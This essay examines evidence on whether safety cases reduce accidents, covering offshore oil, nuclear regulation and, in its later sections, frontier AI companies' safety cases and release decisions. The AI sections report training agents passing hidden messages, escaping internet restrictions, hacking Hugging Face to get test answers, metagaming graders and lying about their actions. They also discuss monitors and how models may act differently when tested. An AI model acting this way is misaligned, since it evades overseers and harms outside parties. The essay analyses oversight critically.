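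Inquiries rarely examine warnings that people heeded, but the Baker Panel's tables contain a partial example. In 2002 auditors at BP's refinery in Carson, California, found 650 pressure relief valves past their inspection dates. These valves stop equipment from bursting, so a stuck one can kill. The refinery's own count of overdue valves was 1,039 at the end of that year, then fell to 601, 254 and 36 in the next three years, and to 18 by July 2006. The audit may not explain the whole decline, since the explosion at Texas City presumably hastened the later inspections, but most of the decline came before the explosion. Over the same period, the number of overdue piping systems at Carson rose from 28 to 362.

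## Outcome studies: did safety-case laws reduce accidents?

Unlike an inquiry, an outcome study includes sites where nothing went wrong. The British North Sea, where safety cases became compulsory after the Piper Alpha disaster, is the obvious place to try such a study.

### How the law should have worked

On 6 July 1988 leaking gas ignited on Piper Alpha, one of the largest oil platforms in the North Sea, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations, and a central one was that offshore operators should write safety cases and submit them to the regulator. The government made this a legal requirement in 1992. By the end of 1995 the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had accepted every British offshore operator's safety cases, as Ali recounts in *The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry*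 (2019), a thesis at the University of Hull.

Peter Wilkinson, an Australian government offshore safety official who supported safety cases, explained in *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (2002) how a safety-case law should prevent accidents. The operator analyses its own platform because it knows the equipment better than any inspector can. It takes more care because specialists at the regulator will challenge the analysis and can stop the platform from operating. The analysis and the challenge expose weaknesses, which the operator corrects by changing equipment or procedures. Once the regulator accepts the case, running the platform in any way the case doesn't describe is an offence, and inspectors check on board that the operator follows the case.

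Some operators did make large changes. While preparing a safety case for a platform built in the 1970s, one operator discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. Another decided to put its crew's living quarters on a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. It based that length on a prediction of what would happen if a riser, a pipe that brings oil or gas up from the seabed, failed on the main platform. Changes like these protect people even if nobody reads the safety case again. But Wilkinson chose these examples as a supporter of safety cases, and does not say on how many platforms the operator changed nothing.

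Risk analysis can also be used to justify making no changes. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran beside the accommodation block, and a risk calculation suggested that no modifications were worthwhile. Good engineering practice suggested otherwise, and the platform eventually got stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and an automatic system for releasing gas pressure. Wilkinson warned that analysts sometimes made such calculations without suitable data, for example by applying failure rates from ordinary valves to very large, individually made ones.

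The last step, running the platform as the safety case describes, is also unreliable. In Wilkinson's experience, accidents usually happen because operators fall short of the standards in their own safety cases. Some badly run installations had submitted good safety cases, and the reverse also occurred. The number of accepted safety cases is therefore no substitute for a count of accidents.

### What the accident figures can show

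Ali cites industry figures in which offshore rates of death and lost-time injury fell substantially after 1997. Oil and gas leaks, which are closer to what destroyed Piper Alpha, did not drop until 2005, and neither did the backlog of safety-critical maintenance. The number of helicopter incidents hardly changed.

These trends begin after HSE had accepted the first safety cases, so they include no earlier data for comparison. If safety cases reduced leaks, they took about ten years to do it. That is possible, since operators replace old equipment slowly, but many other things can change in that time. The fall in injuries is weak evidence that the risk of explosions fell, for the same reason that BP's injury rate was a poor guide to the danger at Texas City.

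Starting the count earlier can make a safety law look more effective than it was, because governments often change these laws after a disaster. Any period that includes 1988 will have far more deaths than the period after it, even if the law did nothing.

Disasters are also too rare for a count of them to show reliably whether a law worked. Suppose an offshore region averages one disaster every ten years, and a new law halves that rate. Researchers agree to credit the law if the region then goes 30 years without a disaster, because the chance of that at the old rate is only about 5% (e^(−3)). At the halved rate, the chance is still only about 22% (e^(−1.5)), so the study would probably miss the law's effect.

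The safety case was one of several changes in this period. Oil companies had started checking their platforms and adding safeguards before Cullen reported, and the operator with the new living quarters acted when it saw that the rules were coming. In 1991 the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. To handle the safety cases, HSE later reorganised its management and introduced peer review of its decisions. Cullen's other recommendations came into effect during these years. National accident totals can't show which of these changes, if any, prevented an accident.

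HSE had to assess the costs and benefits of new laws, and Aberdeen University studied the offshore rules in 1995. According to Wilkinson, the university found greater awareness of risk, better safety management and better-targeted spending, and a follow-up study in 1999 was still positive overall. These improvements should come before a fall in accidents. Onshore chemical plants came under revised safety-report rules in 1999. Ali reports that Fenning and Boath, in research for HSE in 2006, found no tangible sign that these rules had reduced the risk of a major accident. The two findings are compatible, because major accidents are so rare that managers can understand their risks better without any measurable change in how often accidents happen.

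Comparisons between countries have not settled whether safety-case laws reduce accidents. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Commission claimed that safety-case rules could halve major offshore accidents. Ali reports that the sociologist Andrew Hopkins rejected this figure in 2014 as poorly founded and thought the benefit of preventing rare catastrophes could not be quantified. Hopkins used data from Britain and Norway, but Ali lists Norway among the countries that copied the safety case, so comparing the two can't show what happens without one.

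The United States would be a more useful comparison because it did not make safety cases compulsory offshore. Ali cites a 2002 American report and a 2018 British one that both put the death rate in oil and gas at about five times the average for all industries. But these ratios do not show how the two countries' rates of platform disasters compare, because they cover every kind of fatal injury and also depend on how dangerous other jobs are in each country.

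### One company's voluntary safety cases

Ali made a closer comparison using the records of a single company, a national drilling company in the Middle East where he worked as a supervisor. The country recommended safety cases but did not legally require them, and ten of the company's rigs had one. Ali sent a questionnaire to five supervisors on each of the ten rigs, and 42 of the 50 completed it.

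| Supervisors' answers | Number |
|---|---|
| The drilling industry still needs safety cases | 35 of 42 |
| The safety case is an effective tool for preventing major accidents | 27 of 42 |
| There are gaps between the safety case and what happens on the rig | 32 of 42 |
| I have read my rig's whole safety case | 15 of 41 |
| I would encourage managers to get one for a rig that had none | 20 of 42 |

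The last question included a cost of about 200,000 Qatari riyals, which may explain why fewer than half of the respondents would recommend a safety case, although most called it effective. The part they used most was a chart of which jobs the crew may do at the same time, which rig managers had printed and put up around the rigs. A complete safety case can exceed 600 pages, and one objection was that nobody could read hundreds of pages while running a rig.

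Six land rigs received their safety cases in late 2015. They had four major accidents and 28 other incidents in the two years before, and four major accidents and 35 other incidents in the two years after. Ali concluded that safety cases had not reduced the risk, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. If the accidents were independent, these counts would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 80% in the major accident rate to a fivefold rise. Ali also acknowledged that crews may have started to report incidents more honestly, which would make the later years look worse.

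Ali then compared two offshore rigs that had long had safety cases with four that had none, two for each. Over four years, the first rig with a safety case had two major accidents, as did each of its comparison rigs. The second had four, while one of its comparison rigs had two and the other had none. The second rig's supervisors also thought most highly of their safety case, and all five believed that the crew followed it without gaps. The four accidents may have been bad luck, but they are a reason not to treat staff approval as evidence of fewer accidents.

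The thesis doesn't test the British law, because no regulator challenged the safety cases it studied. In Ali's experience, consultants write most such safety cases, and companies usually start work on them after the rig is built and the crew hired, when changing the equipment is harder. Ali quotes Hopkins's view that without an independent regulator's scrutiny, a safety case "may not be worth the paper it is written on". The results fit that view, but confirming it would require a comparison with similar rigs that have a regulator.

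### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases may do harm even if they cost nothing. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is (confirmation bias). At the chemical plant, an engineer who has to show that the automatic trip works might test it ten times under normal conditions, while one who has to find out how it could fail might start by blocking the pressure sensor. Haddon-Cave had made much the same complaint about the Nimrod safety case.

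Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, take this objection seriously. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write a safety case once the system is finished. Writing the safety case early doesn't remove the bias, but it means a fault can still change the design. A regulator who looks for weaknesses also provides some protection, if the inspectors have the time and knowledge to find what the writers missed. The safety cases for Ali's rigs came late and no regulator checked them, so Leveson's criticism applies especially strongly to them.

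### Better than what?

For a NASA report published in 2017, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill collected seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases. According to these claims, they:

- succeed where they are suitable;
- are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone;
- allocate responsibility better;
- organise information better;
- help with modern certification problems;
- offer an efficient route to certification;
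- provide a practical way to show due diligence.

None of the seven claims is that safety cases reduce accidents. The support for the claims came from published literature, in which Habli and colleagues found very little systematic evidence, and from interviews in which people described their own experience.

They do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Few safety activities of any kind have good evidence behind them, so the lack of proof for safety cases isn't by itself a reason to prefer an alternative. A safety case uses money and effort that could go to other safety work, so they ask whether it is better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances.

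One alternative to requiring a safety case is to set detailed rules. Wilkinson describes British regulations of 1965 that barred anyone from using a power press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The rules and their enforcement were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents, and Wilkinson doubted that the rules would have worked as well without active inspectors. Such rules are easy to write for a familiar machine, but much harder for a new type of platform whose hazards nobody has fully worked out. The example also suggests that a good inspectorate may matter more than whether the law sets detailed rules or requires a safety case.

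Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case with a detailed log of hazards and with the records that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would first test whether engineers understood the software's possible failures better with the safety case, and then count safety events over five years of use. A more rigorous argument might make almost no difference to ordinary wheel-brake software but reduce events in software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. Habli and colleagues are unsure whether industry would pay for the study.

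Supporters have relied on weaker evidence. Wilkinson cited the spread of safety cases and their near-universal popularity with managers and most workers at hazardous sites, though Ali notes that he gave no source for their popularity. Spread is a poor measure of success when governments adopt a law because of a disaster. Wilkinson's better argument is that most of the benefit comes from preparing the safety case, when operators discover things about their own plant. The platform modifications and the NHS teams' experience support this, so a shorter document might be enough if the operator still did the analysis.

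### The British nuclear reset

The British government is now trying to shorten safety cases in the nuclear industry. In 2025 it asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on making nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) described safety cases that had grown longer, more complex and more technical, partly because operators wanted to avoid challenges from regulators. Both sides hired consultants, who had little incentive to keep the work simple. Including environmental assessments and planning applications, a project's paperwork often ran to tens of thousands of pages. Fingleton feared that so much detail kept readers from seeing the overall picture.

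Long safety cases are an old problem. Wilkinson wrote in 2002 that the safety cases for some older nuclear sites could consist of thousands of documents. HSE's inspectors had at first pressed for great detail, because a vague promise is hard to judge and harder to enforce. Inspectors still need to enforce safety cases, so asking operators to be brief does not remove this reason for wanting detail.

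Fingleton's taskforce relied on site visits, workshops and written responses, and did not cite individual responses, partly so that people would speak openly. This is a good way to learn what frustrates operators, but operators stand to gain from lighter regulation, and readers can't check what they told the taskforce. In one of the costed examples, Winfrith, a former reactor site in Dorset, lost approval for its asbestos removal plan after a change of regulators and had to obtain another licence. The 12-month delay cost about £4 million, and postponing the next phase added £4.5 million. That is evidence of what inconsistent regulation can cost, but the dispute was not about the length of a safety case.

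The taskforce expected simpler processes to improve safety. Accident figures can't test this, because the industry's safety record is already excellent. The record would look the same whether long safety cases helped to prevent accidents or most of their pages made no difference.

Fingleton wanted operators and regulators to reset their approach by March 2026. Operators would write shorter safety cases for their own use, the staff closest to the hazards would lead the removal of redundant checks, and regulators would challenge needless complexity. The UK government accepted all the recommendations in principle, but allowed more time for this one. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) called safety cases "excessively detailed" and set a deadline of the end of summer 2026 for agreeing a new direction. Ministers expect the industry to adopt the new practices fully by summer 2027.

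Senior executives from the nuclear sites have promised to simplify the structure of their safety cases, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026). In June ONR presented its updated guidance for inspectors as part of carrying out the reset. Its chief nuclear inspector told S&P Global that the reset would require "a mindset shift by regulators and industry".

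The documents can only get so short. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, points out that a safety case must still contain enough technical detail to satisfy ONR. The amount of detail also depends on how small a risk the operator has to discuss. ONR's target for members of the public in normal operation is a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than 1% of the 2.7 that an average person in Britain receives from all sources. Below that level ONR would not normally spend more time on it, but the law still requires the operator to reduce the dose further if that is reasonably practicable. The government has therefore asked for a review of such targets and promised to define in legislation "gross disproportion", the core of the ALARP test.

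The reset could produce better evidence than the offshore rules did if some sites adopted the shorter format a year before others. Researchers could then compare the two groups without waiting for an accident. They could ask shift workers in both groups to find the operating limits for a pump, or ask an independent team to search for hazards missing from the safety cases.

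## Frontier AI: safety cases, risk reports and release decisions

Frontier AI companies are only starting to write safety cases, while Britain's nuclear sites are trying to shorten theirs. Outsiders learn about the AI companies' decisions mostly from the companies' own announcements. These are good evidence of what a company wrote down and when, but weaker evidence of why it acted, because the company chooses which reasons to publish.

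The fullest record comes from OpenAI. In 2026 it paused training twice, released a model it had itself rated "Critical" for hacking ability, and held back another model.

### Arguing that a model cannot scheme

An AI model is "scheming" if it secretly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming. Their main claim was that a model that fails tests of the skills needed for scheming almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Their evidence was that current models did poorly on such tests.

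Those results support the claim only if the tests cover the skills that matter and the models performed as well as they could. Unlike the automatic trip at the chemical plant, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The claim also expires when a more capable model arrives.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepMind's safety case, and an earlier review of it led by Barrett, in an exercise about a fictional company called RobotCorp. RobotCorp's robots work alongside people, and the company wants an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) to write the robots' code. DeepMind's case is about the model, so RobotCorp needs a further argument about how its engineers will check the code and what they will do if the agent misbehaves.

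While developing that argument, the team withdrew a justification for human oversight that it had inherited, and raised three timing problems. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it. The agent may become more capable during the period the safety case covers. And some of its code may already be in robots that customers have bought, so even shutting the agent down quickly would not remove a planted fault from those robots.

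RobotCorp could do this more easily if the model came with a safety case. Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently supply such cases to their customers.

### What older industries would expect

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) judge AI safety cases by the standards of aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Their main objection is that AI researchers mostly argue for safety at release, from tests in which a finished model did nothing dangerous. In aviation, tests such as firing birds at an engine are one step in a longer argument. The engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made while designing it.

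For AI, such decisions might include changing a model's training to limit what it learns about chemical or biological weapons. Managers might also reject a new design whose reasoning would be harder to read. A safety case started just before release comes too late to influence either decision, much as the drilling company's safety cases came after it had built the rigs.

Feakins and colleagues also found claims backed by evidence with no argument connecting the two. One published template for an AI safety case includes the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and supports it directly with evidence. If that evidence were that the model failed 50 hacking exercises, a reader would still need to know why a model that fails those exercises would also fail against a real company's network. No number of exercises could establish that there is no risk.

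They also argue that researchers who recommend safety cases for AI often justify them by their long use in other industries, but that this history gives no reason to expect the same benefits if AI companies borrow the name without the methods. The argument is sound, although the history is weaker evidence than it may seem, since nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases reduced accidents in those industries.

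Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is less persuasive. An influential AI paper suggested that reviewers should read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases. But a document written by people trying to find faults could still counteract the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about.

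All three writers work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation began, so they are defending methods their own university helped to develop. AI developers could answer that they rely on tests because they have little else. Nobody can yet explain from a model's design why it will refuse a dangerous request, the way an engineer can explain from the properties of the metal why a turbine blade will hold. That is a good reason to run many tests, but it doesn't make the resulting argument as strong as the one for the blade.

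### Testing the decision-maker

Even a sound safety case is little use if the person who signs it does not understand it. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now write a coherent-looking safety case that no human has thought through. In the past, a good safety case at least showed that its writers understood the system.

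They propose two additional documents. One, the "Understanding Basis", explains why the argument should be believed. It covers whether the argument is logically sound and supported by facts, whether its simplifications are accurate enough for this decision, and whether it is consistent with what outsiders know. The writers must explain any inconsistencies with that outside knowledge.

The "Personal Understanding Statement" is a small safety case about the decision-maker. Its top claim is that this person understands four subjects well enough to make the decision: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each subject, the person must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, which makes 20 combinations to test. The person also lists what they do not understand and whether it matters.

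In a test of prediction, the manager of the chemical plant might have to say what would happen if the trip worked but somebody had left a drain valve open. In a test of revision, the manager might have to say which X-ray result would make them cancel the restart. QinetiQ's staff signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports, so they would presumably have failed such a test.

The team tried the method by role-play on RobotCorp, and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. They wrote the statements and devised tests, but nobody took the tests, so there is no evidence yet that they can distinguish a manager who understands from one who has memorised the summary. The exercise did lead the team to change the safety argument, the system and the decision under consideration, so preparing the documents helped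 the writers, as it had helped the hospital teams.

A test of understanding also depends on what the examiners know. It can expose a manager who has not read a warning, but probably not one who never received it, which was the problem at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The July incident

In May 2026, during training, some of OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, although the company had meant to prevent both. An internal team saw examples late that month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). At the start of July, the agents' activity caused an outage of a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed exposed credentials, closed a known weakness and later rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed testing its models' hacking skills.

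The leaders who handled the outage did not know that the agents had been using the service to communicate, or what that implied. They repaired the service, which would have been reasonable if the outage had been the only problem. This was a failure at the second of the four steps between a danger and a decision.

Within a few days agents were communicating again. From 10 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to a test they had been unable to solve. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and the next day it connected its own agents to the attack.

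In its first statement, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention what the internal team had seen in May. The statement was explicitly preliminary, and the August account was much more candid, but anyone who read only the July version would have thought the danger had appeared without warning.

OpenAI's later review also found that the rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both risen during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. As with the leaks at Texas City, a chart could have shown these trends if somebody had been plotting them. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A list of the unsolved tasks would have been easy to produce, but its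 relevance to safety is obvious only in hindsight.

OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system, if it had been running on those tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect a different kind of incident.

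### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets thresholds in advance for dangerous abilities. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

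The group works from two documents. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a Capabilities Report (formerly the "Preparedness Scorecard") assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and how well they work. Separating the two is sensible, because a single score could not show whether a low risk came from a harmless model or from a dangerous one with good safeguards.

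On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that early tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, meant it "cannot rule out" the framework's Critical level, as Business Standard's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported. In response, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company acted before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous, whereas the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had to prove the danger first.

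The company had also stopped part of its training for two weeks after the July incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

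When the new monitoring raises one of its most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule again favours stopping, and it reduces the temptation to wait for more evidence.

The large run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. Four days later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and stated that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

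The capability rating and the release decision rest on different kinds of evidence. Testers can show that a model is able to break into well-protected software by watching it do so. Astra got a perfect score on one hacking benchmark, and in expert-led tests it found and exploited unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. But to show that its safeguards are sufficient, the company has to argue that they will not fail, and each test covers only some of the ways they could.

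For example, OpenAI tested its models with prompts designed to trick them into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, someone who tried five such prompts would have about a 36% chance of at least one success with Astra and a 93% chance with Sol. Astra is a large improvement, but its 91.5% refusal rate may make it seem much safer against repeated attempts than it is. OpenAI has further safeguards around the model, and it also ran a separate test that a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

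In another test, modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. But a model that misbehaved in 3% of such situations would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests in a set of 100. Over 10,000 similar situations in real use, it would misbehave about 300 times. More tests would reduce this uncertainty, unless the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested.

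### The system card and its corrections

A system card is the document an AI company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven numbered points for readers who will not read the rest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the same seven points on a separate page.

Most of the seven points describe improvements. The fifth reports in its first sentence that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. This bad news is easy to find, unlike the crucial comparison on Columbia's slide. A reader still has to connect this news with the third point, that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

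If monitors catch 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and raise 100 flags, Sol misbehaved 125 times. If they catch only 40% of Astra's and raise 50 flags, Astra also misbehaved 125 times. Nothing in the card suggests that the monitors' success rate fell by half. OpenAI based its warning largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and other tests found Astra better behaved. But the fifth point affects how much the third should reassure a reader, and a numbered list doesn't show that connection.

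Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card. It explained more fully how the alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) related to the model's training, and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also rewrote a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. The company emphasised that the measurements covered only metagaming that appeared in the model's written reasoning. To "reduce confusion", it removed a chart that compared models on this measure and put examples in its place.

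Examples can explain the term better than a chart, and a misleading chart is worth removing. But examples don't show how often the behaviour occurs or whether it is becoming more common, which was presumably what readers wanted from the chart. A corrected chart with a warning above it would have kept that information.

On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. It also noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and put new results in an appendix. The card lists these changes with their dates at the top, which makes it easier to check than most documents in the hospital and aircraft cases.

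The corrections were not applied consistently. The card's third point now ends with a sentence about the limits of the alignment tests, but the same point in the separate, shorter overview lacks that sentence and ends with the favourable comparison. People who read only the overview most need the caution and are the least likely to see it. None of the corrections could have influenced the release, because the model was already in use.

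### An assumption fails

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training and sent questions to a public chatbot. Nobody seems to have been harmed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

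OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused all training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested the system. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

This is the clearest example in OpenAI's record of a safety case helping the company respond to an incident. A small breach with no victims might have looked like a minor fault in one training run. Because somebody had written the assumption down, the company could see that the breach undermined the argument for every run that depended on the same restrictions.

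The response to the alert was less impressive. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, that was five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August. According to ITHome, the company has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That makes stopping faster once somebody gives the order, but much of the delay in September came before anyone gave it.

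### Writing safety cases for training

Eight days after the breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they probably could not soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications. OpenAI had already used the term "safety case" for the document whose assumption failed, so the term evidently covers documents of very different quality.

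The guidelines cover alignment, containment, monitoring and incident investigation. Two other measures address people's reluctance to find faults. Staff should record dissent, for example by imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why, and senior people, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should approve the run.

The guidelines address part of Feakins and colleagues' objection, because they require an argument while the company can still change the model. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company.

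The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list can cover only the dangers its writers thought of. He also wanted the board to have a veto and companies to treat a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would give managers far more data, because attempts are more common than breaches, and airlines and chemical plants learn from near misses for the same reason.

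In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow the company's releases. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and the company keeps testing its own restrictions by attacking them. These attacks are a better way to support the assumption that failed in September than another inspection of the plans.

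### A model held back

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Thezvi quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done, and that it was sometimes deceptive about its own actions.

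But it gave up less easily when a task became difficult, which Jain described as a trade-off. A customer might have preferred the more persistent model, and an average over all the tests might have hidden the decline. OpenAI evidently treated honesty and authorisation as requirements, so greater persistence could not make up for a decline in either.

In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) traces the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers. In this case, then, people inside the company found a problem, told those with authority, and got the release delayed before any customer was affected.

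OpenAI also lost fairly little by holding the model back. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a strong model that did better on the tests in question, and OpenAI hopes to use the same underlying model in future versions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the decision was a normal business one because users would not have liked the model. The same test results might not have stopped the release if the company's income for the year had depended on it.

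### Documents or events?

The table lists OpenAI's main steps in 2026 with what led to each, according to the company or its staff.

| Date | Step | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Paused internal access to a model built for long tasks | Misbehaviour in use that earlier tests had missed |
| After 21 July | Paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that lacked stricter security | Test results and the framework's Critical threshold |
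| 28 August | Restarted the large training run | New security and safety requirements in place |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | A judgement that safeguards were sufficient |
| Late September | Paused work on the most capable models for 11 days | A breach that disproved an assumption in the safety case |
| 28 September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests and researchers' concerns |

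Events led to three of the five decisions to stop, and tests led to the other two. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest stop prompted by events, after which the company used the failures to write new tests and then restored limited access. Of the two stops prompted by tests, only the one in August was covered by a published rule that specified beforehand what such a result would require.

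The August step is therefore the best evidence that a document can change an expensive decision before anyone is hurt. But it came less than three weeks after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was already stopping work and redirecting staff to safety, so nobody can tell whether the same rule would have had the same effect without such an incident.

### When a report requires no action

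Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios noted when OpenAI slowed Astra. Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead.

Anthropic's revised policy relies on periodic Risk Reports. Such a report can describe the dangers of a company's models in more depth than a system card written for one release, and can state uncertainty openly. But a risk rating has no fixed consequence unless a rule specifies one. If a company would make the same release whether the report rated the risk "low" or "moderate", the report may still inform the public, but it has no value for the release decision.

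The argument about rivals is serious because the downside of waiting depends on what other companies do. It is strongest when the company is behind or level with its rivals. Thezvi thought that Anthropic had a clear lead in September 2026 and could hold back its next large models while OpenAI was being cautious. A company could also write a conditional pause into its policy, for example by promising to stop at a given level of risk for as long as the other leading companies do the same.

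### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. Outside experts use public documents and companies' survey answers to give each company letter grades in several areas, which combine into an overall mark.

The overall mark, like an average on a dashboard, can hide a very low grade. A company with five Bs and one F can score higher than a company with six Cs, even if the F is for keeping control of its own models. Readers can avoid this problem by looking at the separate grades.

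The graders can also judge only what they can find out about. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A company that never measured this would have nothing to disclose, and graders might not realise that anything was missing. The index grades companies, not individual models, so it cannot help anybody decide whether to release a particular model. It is more useful to an investor, a legislator or somebody choosing an employer.

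### Outside auditors

Outsiders can learn more if a company gives them access. After the July incident, OpenAI worked with several outside organizations. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped it check its account of what the agents had done. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the dangers of AI, investigated why the models had misbehaved.

These arrangements differ in who publishes the result. CrowdStrike's work supported OpenAI's own report, so readers see the conclusions OpenAI chose to include. METR and Redwood Research published a separate report on the same day, 26 August, and OpenAI had said beforehand that they would disclose the terms and scope of their work. Publishing separately allows auditors to disagree in public, and readers who know the scope can tell what was not examined.

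The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models, but only where companies cooperate voluntarily. Several outsiders think that is not enough. In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute calls for government-approved regulators to verify safety, and Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge argues that the companies have shown they can't be the only safeguard. John Strand, who owns a security firm, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that the companies had been warning others about the need for safeguards for more than a year without putting them in place themselves.

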